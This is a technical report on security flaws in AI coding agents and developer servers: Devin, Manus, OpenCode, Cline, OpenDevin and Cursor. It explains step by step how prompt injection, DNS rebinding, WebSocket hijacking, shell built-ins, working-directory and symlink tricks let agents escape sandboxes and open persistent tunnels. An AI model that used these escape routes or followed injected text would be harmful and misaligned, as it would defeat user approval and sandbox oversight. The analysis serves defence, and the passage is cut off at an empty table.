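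With an **address allowlist**, a vendor can let only certain internet addresses connect to a published port. Rehberger called this the most obvious practical defence for Manus. It would have made the stolen password useless from any address not on the list, and it does not rely on the user to spot an attack. The list has to be stored where the agent can't change it. An allowlist is inconvenient for people who travel or want to show their work to an outside client. Everyone in an office may share one public address, so an attacker on the office network could still connect.

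Blocking Devin's public domain at a company's firewall would not give the same protection, because the attacker can connect from outside the company's network. Cognition also uses that domain for Devin's code editor and remote desktop, so a block would interfere with normal use.

**Requiring a login on the public link** would have stopped the Devin attack, because the attacker had only the link. Manus's editor required a password, but the agent could read and leak it. If the vendor instead checks the visitor's account before passing on any traffic, the credentials can stay in the user's own browser. A user could undo this protection by saving a login to the same account in the agent's browser profile.

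Closing the channels that leak data prevents the agent from telling the attacker where to connect, but an agent may have several. Devin could send data through its command line, browser, chat images and links. Rehberger found that Cognition had apparently already turned off automatic link previews in Slack, which would have leaked data without a click. A user could still send the data by clicking a prepared link.

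A network allowlist on the agent's machine blocks many of these channels, and NVIDIA lists such limits among its mandatory controls. Anthropic limits network access by default in the Claude Code sessions it hosts. But an allowlist on the agent's machine does not block images in the chat, because the user's browser loads them from a different computer. The vendor has to restrict chat images separately, as Cognition's November option does. Data can also leak through an allowed site if the agent can post messages there that the attacker can read.

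Of the four remedies, a login checked by the vendor is probably the best default for published ports. It protects users who never change a setting, and they can still share a site with chosen people. Limits on outgoing connections are also necessary, because a login on incoming traffic doesn't stop the agent from sending out a secret itself.

### Preview links on other platforms

Several companies already require a login for links of this kind. Namespace, which offers cloud machines for developers, makes visitors log in to open a shared link. Netlify restricts its previews to logged-in collaborators with certain roles, according to its *Dev server* documentation. Microsoft's dev tunnels, which publish services from a developer's own computer, by default let only the person who created the tunnel connect.

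Daytona provides sandboxes in which other companies run agents and apps. One of these companies, Kleap, states in *Live preview* that previews at Daytona addresses are temporary and require authentication. Kleap may have chosen these settings itself, so this does not establish Daytona's defaults.

Cloudflare's sandbox product is more open, because exposing a port creates a public address for the service, according to Cloudflare's *Preview URLs*. Cloudflare also offers quick tunnels, which are protected only by a randomly generated address. The address is hard to guess, but that doesn't help if an agent sends it to an attacker. For production use, Cloudflare recommends routing visitors through the developer's own code, which can include a login check.

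It is harder to tell whether Replit, an online development platform, keeps projects private by default while users are building them. In January 2025, Replit (2025) reminded users that their projects were accessible from the internet even during development. That May, Replit (2025) introduced private development links. One version of Replit's *Development URLs* page describes development links as private by default and requires visitors to log in, while another describes them as public by default and open to anyone with the address. Users can check their own project by opening its link in a private browser window, where they are not logged in.

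According to Cognition, Devin Desktop, its program for the user's own computer, hosts previews locally and displays them beside the agent. The user can test a site without exposing it to the internet, but still needs a shared link to show it to someone elsewhere.

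## Development servers and agent servers that listen without a password

Devin and Manus each had a special tool for making a port public. On an ordinary computer, the server that a developer or agent starts to preview an app may accept connections from other machines without such a tool. Some coding agents also run their own server to receive instructions. If either kind of server has no password, anyone who can connect to it can use it. Listening only on the loopback address keeps other machines out, but web pages open in the developer's own browser can still reach the server.

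### Metro and Vite

Metro is the development server for React Native, a popular framework for building mobile apps. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability CVE-2025-11953 Puts React Native Developers at Risk* (2025) describes a flaw in an add-on package for Metro, part of a set of tools with about two million downloads a week. One of the package's functions opens a web address on the developer's computer, but it passed on whatever text a caller sent without checking that it was a web address. On Windows, the caller could run any command, while on macOS and Linux the caller could start programs but had limited control over their options. In versions before 17.0.0, a caller could only start a program already on the machine.

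Normally, only someone already on the developer's computer could exploit a flaw like this. But Metro listened on all of the computer's addresses by default, while printing that it was starting on localhost. JFrog traced the mismatch to the startup code, which, if the developer gave no address, put "localhost" in the message but passed the server an empty address. Node.js, which runs Metro, treats an empty address as all addresses. An agent that starts Metro and relies on its output would wrongly conclude that the server is private.

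Version 20.0.0 of the package fixes the command flaw. JFrog reported the listening address separately, but that report was only labeled "Informative". JFrog therefore advises developers to set the address to 127.0.0.1 themselves.

Baines (2026), in *Metro4Shell*, reports that the security company VulnCheck recorded attacks using the Metro flaw on its decoy servers on 21 December 2025 and on 4 and 21 January 2026. The attackers set Microsoft's virus scanner to ignore certain folders, then downloaded and ran a program. They delivered the same programs each time, from which Baines infers that these were real operations and not just testing. Decoys can't show how many developers the attackers reached, but SecurityWeek reported that thousands of React Native servers were accessible from the internet.

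Public warnings came late. In late January, EPSS, a widely used forecast of whether attackers will exploit a flaw, still gave this one a probability of 0.4 percent. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of known exploited flaws on 5 February, according to the entry *CVE-2025-11953* in the US National Vulnerability Database.

Vite's flaw exposed fewer people because the server listens only on localhost by default. The flaw affected only apps whose developers had explicitly exposed the server to the network, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-30208*, which lists fixes in five release lines. Vite refuses requests for files outside approved folders, but a caller could get past this check by adding certain characters to the requested address, because one part of Vite's code removed them and another part did not allow for them. The caller could then read files elsewhere on the computer,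 which might include the developer's keys, but could not run commands.

It is less clear whether attackers used this flaw. HOL's *server.fs.deny bypassed* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability tracker, did not mark it as known exploited when HOL checked its sources in November 2026. But CISA added a closely related Vite flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 22 January 2026, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-31125*. In the oldest release line, version 4.5.10 fixed the first flaw but not the second, so a developer who stopped updating there was still vulnerable.

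### Cross-origin requests and OpenCode

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent with a terminal interface and a server that carries out its tasks. Before version 1.0.216, the server started automatically and had no password. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* (2026) describes functions that let a caller read files, open a terminal and run commands with the user's permissions. Any program on the computer or website the user visited could call them.

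A web page can attempt this because its script runs on the visitor's computer, where 127.0.0.1 refers to that computer. A request from the script to a local server never passes through the router. The browser's same-origin policy normally protects the server by stopping a script from one origin from reading responses from another. An origin is the combination of a scheme (such as http), a host name and a port.

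Servers can relax the policy through Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS), a set of response headers that list which other sites have permission. For many kinds of request, the browser checks for this permission before sending the request. OpenCode's server gave every site permission, so a page on a hostile site could open a session, read its identifier in the response and use it to run a command. The person who reported the flaw confirmed that this worked in Firefox.

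CORS gives limited protection. Browsers send simple requests, such as an ordinary form submission, without first checking whether the server allows them. For these requests, CORS can only stop the script from reading the response, so any action the server takes on receiving them still happens. Programs other than browsers can ignore CORS altogether.

The reporter emailed OpenCode's developers on 17 November 2025 and had received no response when the advisory appeared in January. At that time, CISA knew of a proof of concept but no attacks, according to GCVE's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-22812* (2026). Developers of other tools have made the same mistake. In July 2026, GCVE listed a flaw in Nx, a tool for building software, whose local server also let any website read its responses. The flaw usually leaked information about the project and rarely let a site run commands.

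By August 2026, OpenCode's server gave no outside site permission by default, though a password was still optional, according to OpenCode's *Server* documentation. Restricting which sites have permission doesn't stop another OpenCode flaw, described in Endor Labs' *Malicious website can execute commands on the local system through XSS*. A hostile site could use this flaw to run its own script inside OpenCode's local web page, where the browser treats the script as part of OpenCode. A password may not help either, because the script could use a session that the developer has already signed in to.

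### WebSockets and Cline

Cline is another widely used open-source coding agent. Its Kanban feature shows the agent's tasks on a board in the browser, and a server on the loopback address passes information between the board and the agent. Layani (2026), in *Hijacking the Agent*, found that any website could connect to that server. The attack worked in Chrome, Firefox and Arc.

The Kanban server used WebSockets, connections that stay open so that both sides can send messages at any time. A WebSocket starts as a web request to switch to this kind of connection. The browser adds an Origin header naming the site the page came from but does not apply CORS, so if the server accepts the request, the page's script can read and write freely. The server therefore has to check the Origin header itself and refuse unfamiliar sites. The WebSocket standard recommends this check, but the Kanban server neither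 checked the header nor asked for credentials.

The server had three WebSocket channels, all of them open to any site:

- One sent the state of the workspace, including folder locations, task descriptions, Git branches and the user's conversations with the agent. It went on sending updates as the developer worked.
- One carried keystrokes to the agent's terminal.
- One could stop a running task.

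A hostile page could use the first channel to find a running task and the second to type an instruction into its terminal. Under Cline's default setting, the agent could then follow that instruction by running commands on the developer's computer without approval. Injecting an instruction required an active task, but the information leak did not.

The result resembles prompt injection, except that the text arrived through the channel for the user's own input, so a model that had learned to ignore every instruction in web pages and files would still have followed it. Layani recommends turning on approval as a precaution. That should help, but it might not be enough by itself, since a page that can type into a terminal might also be able to answer the approval request there.

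*Cross the Cline* (Layani, 2026) reports that version 0.1.66 of the Kanban package fixes the flaw. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-44211* repeats an older statement that no patch was available at publication, and lists a proof of concept but no attacks. GitHub Advisory Database's *Cline Kanban Server has a Cross-Origin WebSocket Hijacking Vulnerability* (2026) recommends an Origin check together with a session token. The server would create a random token when it starts, one that other sites could not guess, give it to its own page and require it on every connection.

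Two months later, the same check turned out to be missing from another Cline server, the Hub dashboard. OSV's *Cross-Origin WebSocket Hijacking in Cline Hub Dashboard* (2026) explains that the dashboard accepted connections without a secret if it listened only on 127.0.0.1 and nobody had set one. This exemption suggests that the developers still considered the loopback address sufficient protection. A hostile site could read the workspace's state and change the agent's settings for MCP servers. Version 3.0.30 fixes this. NVD's *CVE-2024-5820* describes a similar problem in Devika, an earlier coding agent, whose unprotected WebSocket let websites issue commands to the agent.

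### DNS rebinding and OpenDevin

DNS is the system that translates domain names into numeric addresses. The same-origin policy compares names, not the addresses behind them, and DNS rebinding takes advantage of this:

1. The developer opens a page on the attacker's domain. The attacker's DNS server supplies the address of a real web server and tells the browser to remember it only briefly.
2. The page loads, and its script waits until the browser has to look up the address again.
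3. The script makes another request to the same domain. This time, the attacker's DNS server supplies a local address.
4. The browser sends the request to the developer's own computer. The scheme, name and port have not changed, so the browser lets the script read the response without any permission through CORS.

sec.today's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in Open Devin (Autonomous AI Software Engineer)* describes this attack on OpenDevin, an open-source agent inspired by Devin, in April 2024. In that version, the attacker's DNS server supplied both addresses at once, and the browser fell back to the local one when it could not reach the attacker's server. The researcher also found that OpenDevin's function for opening project files accepted names that led outside the project folder. It could return the agent's logs, which contained sensitive data, and the file in which Linux stores password hashes.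 Through DNS rebinding, a website could have read such files too. OpenDevin's developers fixed both flaws quickly.

A server can detect DNS rebinding by checking the Host header, where the browser puts the name of the site it is trying to reach. The header still contains the attacker's domain after the domain's address changes, so a local server that accepts only "localhost" and "127.0.0.1" in that header will refuse the request. An encrypted connection also helps, because the local server has no valid certificate for the attacker's domain.

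### Which defences stop which callers

The checks overlap only partly, so a server that has one of them may still be open by another route.

| Defence | Another device on the network | Cross-origin request | WebSocket from another site | DNS rebinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening only on 127.0.0.1 | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| CORS permission only for trusted sites | No effect | Keeps responses private, but simple requests still arrive | No effect | No effect |
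| Origin check | No effect, since a program can fake the header | Stops requests that carry the header | Stops it | Stops WebSockets, but ordinary requests may lack the header |
| Host check | No effect, since a program can fake the header | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| Secret token with every request | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |

A token covers every column if the page itself has to send it. Browsers attach cookies automatically, sometimes to requests that another site started, so a server that relies on a login cookie still needs the Origin check. The token also has to be kept from the agent, which was not done with the password for Manus's code editor.

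Starting with version 142, Chrome may ask the user before a website contacts the local network, while Firefox did not ask, according to the OpenCode advisory from GitHub Advisory Database. Chrome's request protects people whose local servers have no checks. It is unclear how much it would have helped against the Cline attack, because Layani does not say which version of Chrome the attack worked in. Developers may also approve the request out of habit, since some legitimate tools need the same access.

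OpenCode now uses a password by default. According to OpenCode's *Web* documentation from December 2026, the server listens only on localhost, and a user connects a browser through a link that works once and expires after five minutes. However, the instructions for running OpenCode in a container publish the port on all of the host's addresses, which is Docker's default. The password is then the main protection, but the example sends it over unencrypted HTTP, so anyone who intercepts the traffic could read it.

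### What an injected instruction adds

None of these attacks needed prompt injection, so the servers would have been just as open even if the model had resisted every injected instruction. Outsiders could reach Metro because of the address it listens on by default, and websites could reach OpenCode and Cline because the developer had them running.

Injected text could create a new exposure by getting the agent to start a server the user never asked for. The nearest documented case is Devin's file server, described by Embrace The Red. Injected text could also get the agent to start a server the user does want, but on 0.0.0.0 instead of the loopback address. None of the reports on these flaws describes the second attack, so for now it is only a plausible risk.

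Such an instruction would be easy to disguise. Developers often make a server listen on every address so they can test a site on their phone, and a server in a container usually has to do so to be reachable from outside the container. A README that recommends the setting therefore looks normal. But with an unpatched copy of Vite, the setting lets other devices read the developer's files.

A confirmation step helps only if the agent can't complete it. OpenCode prompts the user to confirm before it first makes its server reachable from the internet through a relay. If no one is at the terminal, the command fails unless it includes an option that accepts the exposure, but an agent with permission to run any command could include that option. Once someone has accepted, OpenCode doesn't show the prompt again. An attacker would still need the server's password.

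Injected text could also use a server that is already open. Older versions of OpenCode accepted commands from any program on the computer. If a sandboxed command can connect to the host's localhost, as it can on a Mac with the setting Anthropic warns about, it could make an unprotected agent server outside the sandbox do what the sandbox forbids. Docker's control socket creates a similar risk.

A sandbox can keep commands from exposing a server to other machines by letting them listen only on loopback, whatever the model has read. Layani suggests using firewall rules or company policies to limit which programs may open ports, and keeping a list of every tool that opens them. Blocking connections from other machines would not have stopped the attack on Cline, because the browser and the server were on the same computer.

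## Cursor before version 3.0, with movable limits and a built-in tunnel

Cursor, the code editor in which Liu and colleagues measured a success rate of 83.4 percent, runs on the developer's computer. Unlike the early servers of OpenCode and Cline, its agent had barriers that could limit the damage when the model followed injected text. Between January and July 2026, researchers at three security companies published ways to bypass those barriers. Their attacks changed what an approved command did or wrote files outside the project, and one gave an outsider lasting access through the editor's built-in tunnel program.

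### Why commands ran without approval

In 2025, Cursor asked the user before running each terminal command unless the user turned on automatic running. Users who turned it on could keep an allowlist of commands. A shell, the program that runs typed commands, can run several commands from one line of text. Vulners' *CVE-2025-54131 Cursor bypasses its allow list to execute arbitrary commands* describes a flaw in versions before 1.3 that let an attacker get past the list with shell symbols that insert one command into another.

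In an October 2025 copy of its *Agent Security* page, Cursor told users that it did not consider the allowlist a security control. It had also noticed that users allowed too much. Some had allowed an entire shell, which can run anything, and even allowing a file-search command gave the agent more power than Cursor wanted.

For version 2.0, Cursor therefore added a sandbox on the Mac instead of a more detailed allowlist. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, a sandboxed command could read most of the computer but write only to the open project and a temporary folder, and it had no network access. It could run without approval because the operating system limited the damage it could do. The model could request to run a command outside the sandbox, but the user had to approve it.

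*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) gives the main reason for this design as approval fatigue, which gets worse when people run several agents at once. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stopped 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. That figure measures convenience and doesn't show how many harmful commands the sandbox blocked.

Cursor's engineers chose Seatbelt for the Mac after considering three alternatives. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Containers could run only Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, but Chrome still uses it. Cursor generates a Seatbelt profile, a list of what a command may and may not do, from the current settings each time, so unsafe values in those settings make the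 profile unsafe.

An agent's command on a Mac faced two layers of protection. A parser in Cursor read the command's text and decided whether it needed approval. The kernel then enforced the Seatbelt profile on whatever the command did. The parser had to predict a command's effect from its wording, which is much harder than refusing a forbidden write when it happens.

### Shell built-ins and CVE-2026-22708

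Most shell commands start a separate program, but a few, known as built-ins, are part of the shell itself. They are often built in because they change the shell's state, such as the current folder or the environment variables. Changes like these have little visible effect, but they can alter what every later command does.

Lisichkin (2026) of Pillar Security, which researches attacks on AI systems, reports in *The Agent Security Paradox* that Cursor's parser overlooked shell built-ins. Cursor's servers checked whether a command would start a program, and treated several built-ins as safe because they did not. These built-ins ran without approval even when the user's allowlist was empty.

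An attacker could use this to change what a harmless command does. Git, for example, can send its output to a separate display program named in an environment variable. Injected text could make the agent set that variable to the attacker's program. When the agent later asked to list the project's branches, the user would see an ordinary Git command, and approving it would run the attacker's program. If Git was on the allowlist, the program would run without the user being asked.

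Lisichkin also adapted a longer chain that Luke Jahnke of the security firm Elttam published in 2020. It used three variables to make an ordinary Python script load a joke module that normally opens a web comic. The module instead started a Perl program that ran the attacker's code. The chain had little practical use then, because anyone who could set variables on another person's machine could usually run a program there anyway. With a coding agent, someone who can only write a README or an issue comment might be able to set them.

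Some of the attacks needed no later command. Lisichkin found that certain syntax let a shell built-in write to a file or run code immediately, so the user had nothing to approve.

The attacks got past the approval step, not the kernel's limits, although Lisichkin calls the flaw a sandbox bypass. Pillar reported it to Cursor on 11 August 2025, before Cursor had rolled out its sandbox. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708*, the official record, likewise describes a problem with running commands automatically in allowlist mode. For simplicity, Lisichkin typed the instructions for the Python chain directly to the agent. This shows that the commands worked once the model issued them, but not how often a stranger's text would get the model to issue them.

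Lutra Security's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) lists a severity score of 7.2 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the CVSS scale, while CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22708* lists 9.8 under version 3.1. The assessors also disagreed about the attack. The lower score is based on a complex attack that depends on particular conditions, and the higher one on an attack of low complexity.

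Cursor acknowledged a "systemic issue" in September 2025 and fixed the flaw in version 2.3. It now asks for approval whenever the parser cannot classify a command. Previously, a command that the parser didn't recognise as a program could run without approval. Allowlisted commands can still be unsafe in some environments, and Lisichkin warns that people who rely on predictable allowlists remain at risk.

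Lisichkin would replace allowlists with an isolated environment where agents can run any command. This is reasonable because shell commands are hard to parse, and Docker, which later reproduced this flaw in its own virtual-machine product, takes a similar approach. But isolation also depends on someone setting its limits correctly, and two later sets of findings about Cursor concerned mistakes in those limits.

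### NomShub and the home directory

*NomShub* (Vikkii and Rousseau, 2026) describes another attack that relied on built-ins. Vikkii and Rousseau work at Straiker, which sells security for AI agents. They found the attack on 16 January 2026, two days after Pillar published its findings, and the copy of Cursor's tunnel program they examined has a signing date of 22 January. At least part of their work therefore involved a build newer than the 2.3 fix, which suggests that the fix did not cover every dangerous use of built-ins.

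Vikkii and Rousseau describe a parser in the editor, whereas Lisichkin describes a check on Cursor's servers, so they may have studied two components with the same weakness. In either case, the parser looked for program names and did not track changes made by built-ins.

NomShub exploited this by changing the current folder. Injected text got the agent to move the shell from the project to the user's home directory, which holds personal files and settings. The agent then used an ordinary text-printing command to overwrite a startup file there. The command gave only a short file name, which the shell interprets relative to the current folder. The parser treated the command as harmless output.

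Zsh, the usual shell on a Mac, reads that file every time it starts, so the next terminal window, or the next program to open a Zsh shell, would run a script the agent had prepared. These shells ran outside the sandbox, with the user's full access to files and the network.

The kernel should have refused the write, but Vikkii and Rousseau say Cursor's Seatbelt profile allowed writes throughout the home directory. Their account conflicts with Cursor's announcement that the 2.0 sandbox limited writes to the project and a temporary folder. The command may have run outside the sandbox, since Cursor fell back on the old allowlist for models that did not support sandboxing. But Vikkii and Rousseau maintain that the escape worked with every protection enabled. They also report that Cursor rated the escape as high severity, paid a bounty for it and confirmed a fix in version 3.0, so the escape appears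 to have been real even if their account of the profile is wrong.

Restricting the kernel profile to the workspace would have stopped this write even with a faulty parser. Vikkii and Rousseau recommended that change and a parser that recognises built-ins. The kernel limit is more dependable because it applies to the file's actual location and doesn't require Cursor to understand every shell feature.

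### A lasting shell through Cursor's own tunnel

Writing to a startup file let the attacker run code on the machine but gave no convenient way to control it. To get that control, Vikkii and Rousseau used a tunnel program that Cursor installs with the editor. The program lets a developer work on a computer remotely through a relay in Microsoft's dev tunnels service. In December 2025, a Cursor engineer wrote on the company's forum that Cursor did not natively support remote tunnels, but the program was present and worked.

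Microsoft's relay requires a login, and the tunnel program gets one through GitHub's device code flow, a login method for devices without a browser. The attack used it as follows:

1. The agent stops any running tunnel, clears the saved GitHub login and starts the tunnel program again. The program obtains a short code from GitHub.
2. Normally, the user would enter that code on GitHub's website to link the tunnel to their own account. The agent instead sends the code to the attacker.
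3. The attacker enters the code while logged in to the attacker's GitHub account.
4. The relay now treats the attacker as an authorised user of a tunnel into the victim's computer.

As in the Devin case, the agent only had to send out a short piece of text. But a login requirement did not help here, because the agent let the attacker choose which account to link. By default, Microsoft admits only the tunnel's creator, but this did not keep the attacker out because the relay treated the attacker's account as the creator's.

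Vikkii and Rousseau worked out the tunnel's protocol to see what a connected attacker could do. The program on the victim's computer accepted any connection the relay approved, without requiring further credentials. The attacker could run commands, read and change files, and forward connections to other ports, such as one used by a development server on the loopback address.

The attacker could reconnect without repeating the prompt injection. Access lasted as long as the tunnel program was running, the GitHub authorisation remained valid and the tunnel stayed registered. Closing the program might end access only until the next shell opened, when the altered startup file could launch the script again. Someone cleaning up the machine would have to restore that file, stop the tunnel and remove its registration.

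Antivirus software is less likely to flag this program than ordinary malware, because the program is a genuine part of Cursor and has a valid developer signature. Its traffic also looks like a developer's normal traffic to Microsoft's cloud. Vikkii and Rousseau cite a September 2024 report by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 that the Chinese espionage group Stately Taurus had used tunnels from Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, against governments in Southeast Asia. That group did not need a coding agent, but NomShub would use one to let injected text start a similar tunnel without an intruder already on the machine.

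Straiker's claim that network detection is nearly impossible seems too strong. A company whose developers don't use remote tunnels could block the relay or raise an alarm when the tunnel program starts. Vikkii and Rousseau themselves advise users to watch for unexpected copies of the program. Detection is much harder in a company where developers use tunnels every day.

They also recommended that Cursor require explicit user confirmation before any tunnel operation, or prevent agents from starting tunnels at all. Users could usually judge such a request easily, since installing a project rarely requires remote access to the whole computer. The fix they report for version 3.0 concerns the sandbox escape, and it is unclear whether Cursor also changed the tunnel program.

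### What NomShub needed from the user

In Straiker's demonstration, the user opened a template for a web application and asked the agent to set it up. The agent then read the README, where the researchers had injected text in the form of a setup guide. Straiker's announcement nevertheless describes the attack as requiring the user only to open a malicious repository, and SecurityWeek's *Cursor AI Vulnerability Exposed Developer Devices* repeats this claim.

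The user's request gives the agent a reason to read the README and run commands. Opening the same folder only to look at the code would not have reproduced the demonstration. The need for a request doesn't make the attack unrealistic, because people very often ask agents to set up new projects. But it does weaken Straiker's severity argument, which compares opening a repository with opening a file under Microsoft's rules for rating flaws.

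Straiker also describes the escape as "100% reliable". This refers to what happens after the agent issues the command, not to how often the model follows the injected text. The escape did not depend on precise timing or on the state of another program, so the same command should produce the same result each time. Vikkii and Rousseau don't report how many times they tried the injection or how often the model followed it, and they don't name the model.

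If the model followed the injected text in 10 percent of attempts, the whole attack would work at most 10 percent of the time, even if the escape never failed. The rate could be lower still, because the agent also had to start the tunnel and send out the code. But an attacker who publishes a repository can wait for many people to open it.

Straiker reported the attack on 2 February 2026. Cursor released the fix on 2 April, and Straiker published the details the next day, leaving users little time to update.

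### DuneSlide and the working directory

Cato Networks, a network security company, reported two more flaws to Cursor in February 2026 under the name DuneSlide. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes them as independent, though both let an agent write outside the project. Either flaw alone was enough to disable the sandbox.

One flaw involved the working directory, the folder in which a command starts. Cursor let each sandboxed command write to that folder. By default, it was the project's main folder, but the model could specify a different one through Cursor's terminal tool. Cursor then made that folder writable without checking that it was inside the project.

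The setting lets an agent start each command in the right place, for example when a project has separate folders for a website and its server. The mistake was to let the same value also determine what the kernel would permit. Injected text could get the model to name a folder outside the project, and the kernel would then correctly enforce a profile that was too broad.

This broke the rule that a confined program must not set its own limits. The harness can accept a working directory from the model, but it has to check that the directory is within limits set by the user or administrator. If it isn't, the harness should refuse the command or ask the user. NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail* classifies the flaw as path traversal, the general term for getting a program to use files outside its intended directory.

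Ravia's example targeted the helper program that Cursor used to apply the sandbox. An agent that overwrote the helper could run later commands without restrictions within the same response, so the attacker would not have to wait for a new terminal window, as they would with NomShub's startup file. Other writable locations, including shell startup files, would also have worked.

The example also suggests preventing the user's account from modifying the sandbox's own program. An agent then could not disable the sandbox by replacing that program, even if the writable area were set incorrectly. The agent could still damage other files, so the sandbox would still need a correct boundary.

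### A failed path check

DuneSlide's other flaw involved a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location. A link inside the project can lead to a file outside it, so checking only the link's name is not enough. Before writing a file, Cursor tried to find the path's real location, a step called canonicalization, and checked whether that location was inside the project.

Sometimes the first step failed because the target didn't exist or Cursor lacked permission to read part of the path. Cursor then went back to the original path, which appeared to be inside the project, and allowed the write. An attacker could have the agent create a link to a target that Cursor could write to but not inspect. Cursor's check would fail to follow the link, but the operating system would follow it when writing the file.

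A check that cannot finish must count as a failure. Cursor had the information it needed to be cautious, because its check had not established where the file was. NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail* confirms that Cursor instead fell back to the original path and wrote without asking for approval.

Developers may have included the fallback for convenience, because an agent often creates new files, and a new file has no existing location to look up. A safer method would check the folder that will contain the new file, which should already exist, and refuse to follow a link at the final step. If Cursor still couldn't determine the folder's location, it could ask the user.

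This attack used the agent's file-writing tool, so the Seatbelt profile for terminal commands did not provide a second check on the write. Claude Code's command sandbox has the same gap. A harness needs to either put its file-writing tools under the same kernel rules or make its own path checks equally strict.

Both flaws have a score of 9.8. Intruder's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) lists that score for the working-directory flaw under CVSS 3.1, and 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. The NVD entries list the same 9.3 for each flaw. These scores measure how serious a successful attack would be and how accessible the flaw is to an attacker, but not how likely a model is to follow the injected text.

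In the attacks Cato calls "zero-click", the user did not have to approve a dangerous action, but did have to ask the agent something that led it to read the attacker's text. The official records call this a "benign prompt". It might be a question that required a web search or a lookup through an MCP server.

### The dispute over MCP servers

Cursor rejected Cato's reports on 23 February, four days after receiving them. According to Ravia, the company said that misuse of MCP servers was outside its threat model, the set of attackers and methods its defences are supposed to address. Cursor applied this exclusion even to a standard service such as the project tracker Linear.

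Asking users to take responsibility for the servers they connect makes some sense. Users must approve each connection, and Cursor cannot make a server trustworthy if its operator is hostile.

But even a trustworthy server can return text written by a stranger, so approving a service doesn't mean approving everything its users write. Linear, for example, might return a customer's bug report unaltered, including instructions meant for an agent. Tenet Security's attack through Sentry worked this way.

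Cato's other example also undermines the exclusion, because the injected text could come from a web search with no MCP server involved. The faulty working-directory and path checks would behave the same way wherever the text came from. A sandbox is most useful after the model has made a bad decision, so excluding a common cause of bad decisions would leave little reason to have one.

Ravia escalated the reports to Cursor's security team on 26 February, and the team reopened them. Cursor confirmed on 1 April that version 3.0 would fix the working-directory flaw. That version came out the next day, 42 days after Cato's first report. Cursor did not confirm until 1 June that the release had also fixed the path check.

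SecurityWeek's *Critical Cursor AI Code Editor Flaws* reports that the CVE identifiers were assigned in early June. NVD published the entries on 25 June, 84 days after the fix. A company that updated software only when its vulnerability scanner reported a CVE could have kept using an affected version for all of that time. Cato waited until 1 July to publish the details, which gave users much longer to install version 3.0 than Straiker had given them.

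### Cursor's present sandbox

Cursor has continued to move away from asking about every command. Cursor's *Run Modes*, in a copy from late November 2026, lists Auto-review as the recommended default since version 3.6 in May. In this mode, Cursor handles each tool call in three stages:

1. It immediately runs a call that is on the allowlist.
2. It runs other shell commands in the sandbox if they can work within the sandbox's limits.
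3. It sends everything else to a classifier, a small language model on Cursor's servers.

Cursor's default limits for sandboxed commands are now more detailed than in its 2.0 announcement. The *sandbox.json reference* describes the settings that administrators and users can change.

| Action by a sandboxed command | Default | Available change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing files | Allowed in the project and temporary folders | Settings can add folders or make the project read-only |
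| Changing editor settings or Git hooks | Blocked | The sandbox settings file cannot remove this protection |
| Reading files outside the project | Allowed, including the folder that normally holds SSH login keys | Since version 3.23, users can restrict reading to the project and approved locations |
| Connecting to the internet | Allowed only to listed hosts, including many used for installing software | Users can shorten the list or allow all hosts |
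| Connecting to private or loopback addresses | Blocked | Administrators can add their own network rules |

The block on loopback addresses normally keeps a sandboxed command from using unprotected local servers like OpenCode's. The broad permission to read files is a weaker choice. An agent may need system libraries outside the project, but it rarely needs the user's login keys. Restricting reads to the project reduces the damage if a command manages to send data out through one of the listed hosts.

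A command that fails because of a sandbox limit can run again outside the sandbox if the classifier allows it. The kernel still enforces the limits inside the sandbox, but a language model now makes some of the decisions about which commands may run outside it. Cursor acknowledges that the classifier can wrongly allow or wrongly block a command.

The classifier can read project files before deciding, including a script that the command would run, so injected text in the script can reach it. On this page, Cursor does not give a success rate for attacks on the classifier, so it is hard to estimate how much the classifier affects the overall risk.

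A project can also include its own sandbox settings, which override the user's personal settings. This lets a team share access to the same folders and network hosts, but it also means a stranger's repository may set some of the sandbox's limits. The agent cannot edit the settings file, but that restriction doesn't protect against settings that arrived with the project. Administrators can impose rules that project settings cannot weaken, and users should inspect a project's settings before running an agent on unfamiliar code.

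Cursor has a workspace trust feature that asks whether to open a new project in a restricted mode, but it is off by default. Restricted mode disables Cursor's AI functions. The current version of Cursor's *Agent Security* recommends using a basic text editor for untrusted repositories. That advice is safe, but it rules out using the agent to examine unfamiliar code, which many people would want to do.

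The same page describes the run modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". It also says that terminal commands need approval by default, which does not fit the description of Auto-review in *Run Modes*. Users can check which mode is active in Cursor's settings.

Reports of sandbox escapes continued after version 3.0. *cursor — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, a list of the product's CVEs, includes two from August 2026. One involves containers with extra privileges, and the other altered Python environments that a program outside the sandbox could later use.

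## Pillar Security's seven findings on files and services outside the sandbox

On 20 July 2026, Pillar Security, which had earlier reported the flaw with shell built-ins in Cursor, published seven more ways around the limits on coding agents. The findings cover Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI (an agent for the terminal) and Antigravity (a code editor with a built-in agent). In most of them, the agent wrote only inside the project folder, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran what the agent had written. NomShub and DuneSlide, by contrast, had let an agent write outside the project folder.

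Code editors start many such programs. One looks for copies of Python, another uses Git to find changed files, and another runs the project's saved build commands. These programs have the user's full permissions and take their settings from files in the project folder, which developers used to assume a person had written or reviewed. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, argue that an agent's reach therefore includes every file it can write that another program will later trust. The security company Cymulate had already described a similar method earlier in 2026, according to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*.

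| Product | What went wrong | Kind of fault | Status or advisory in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
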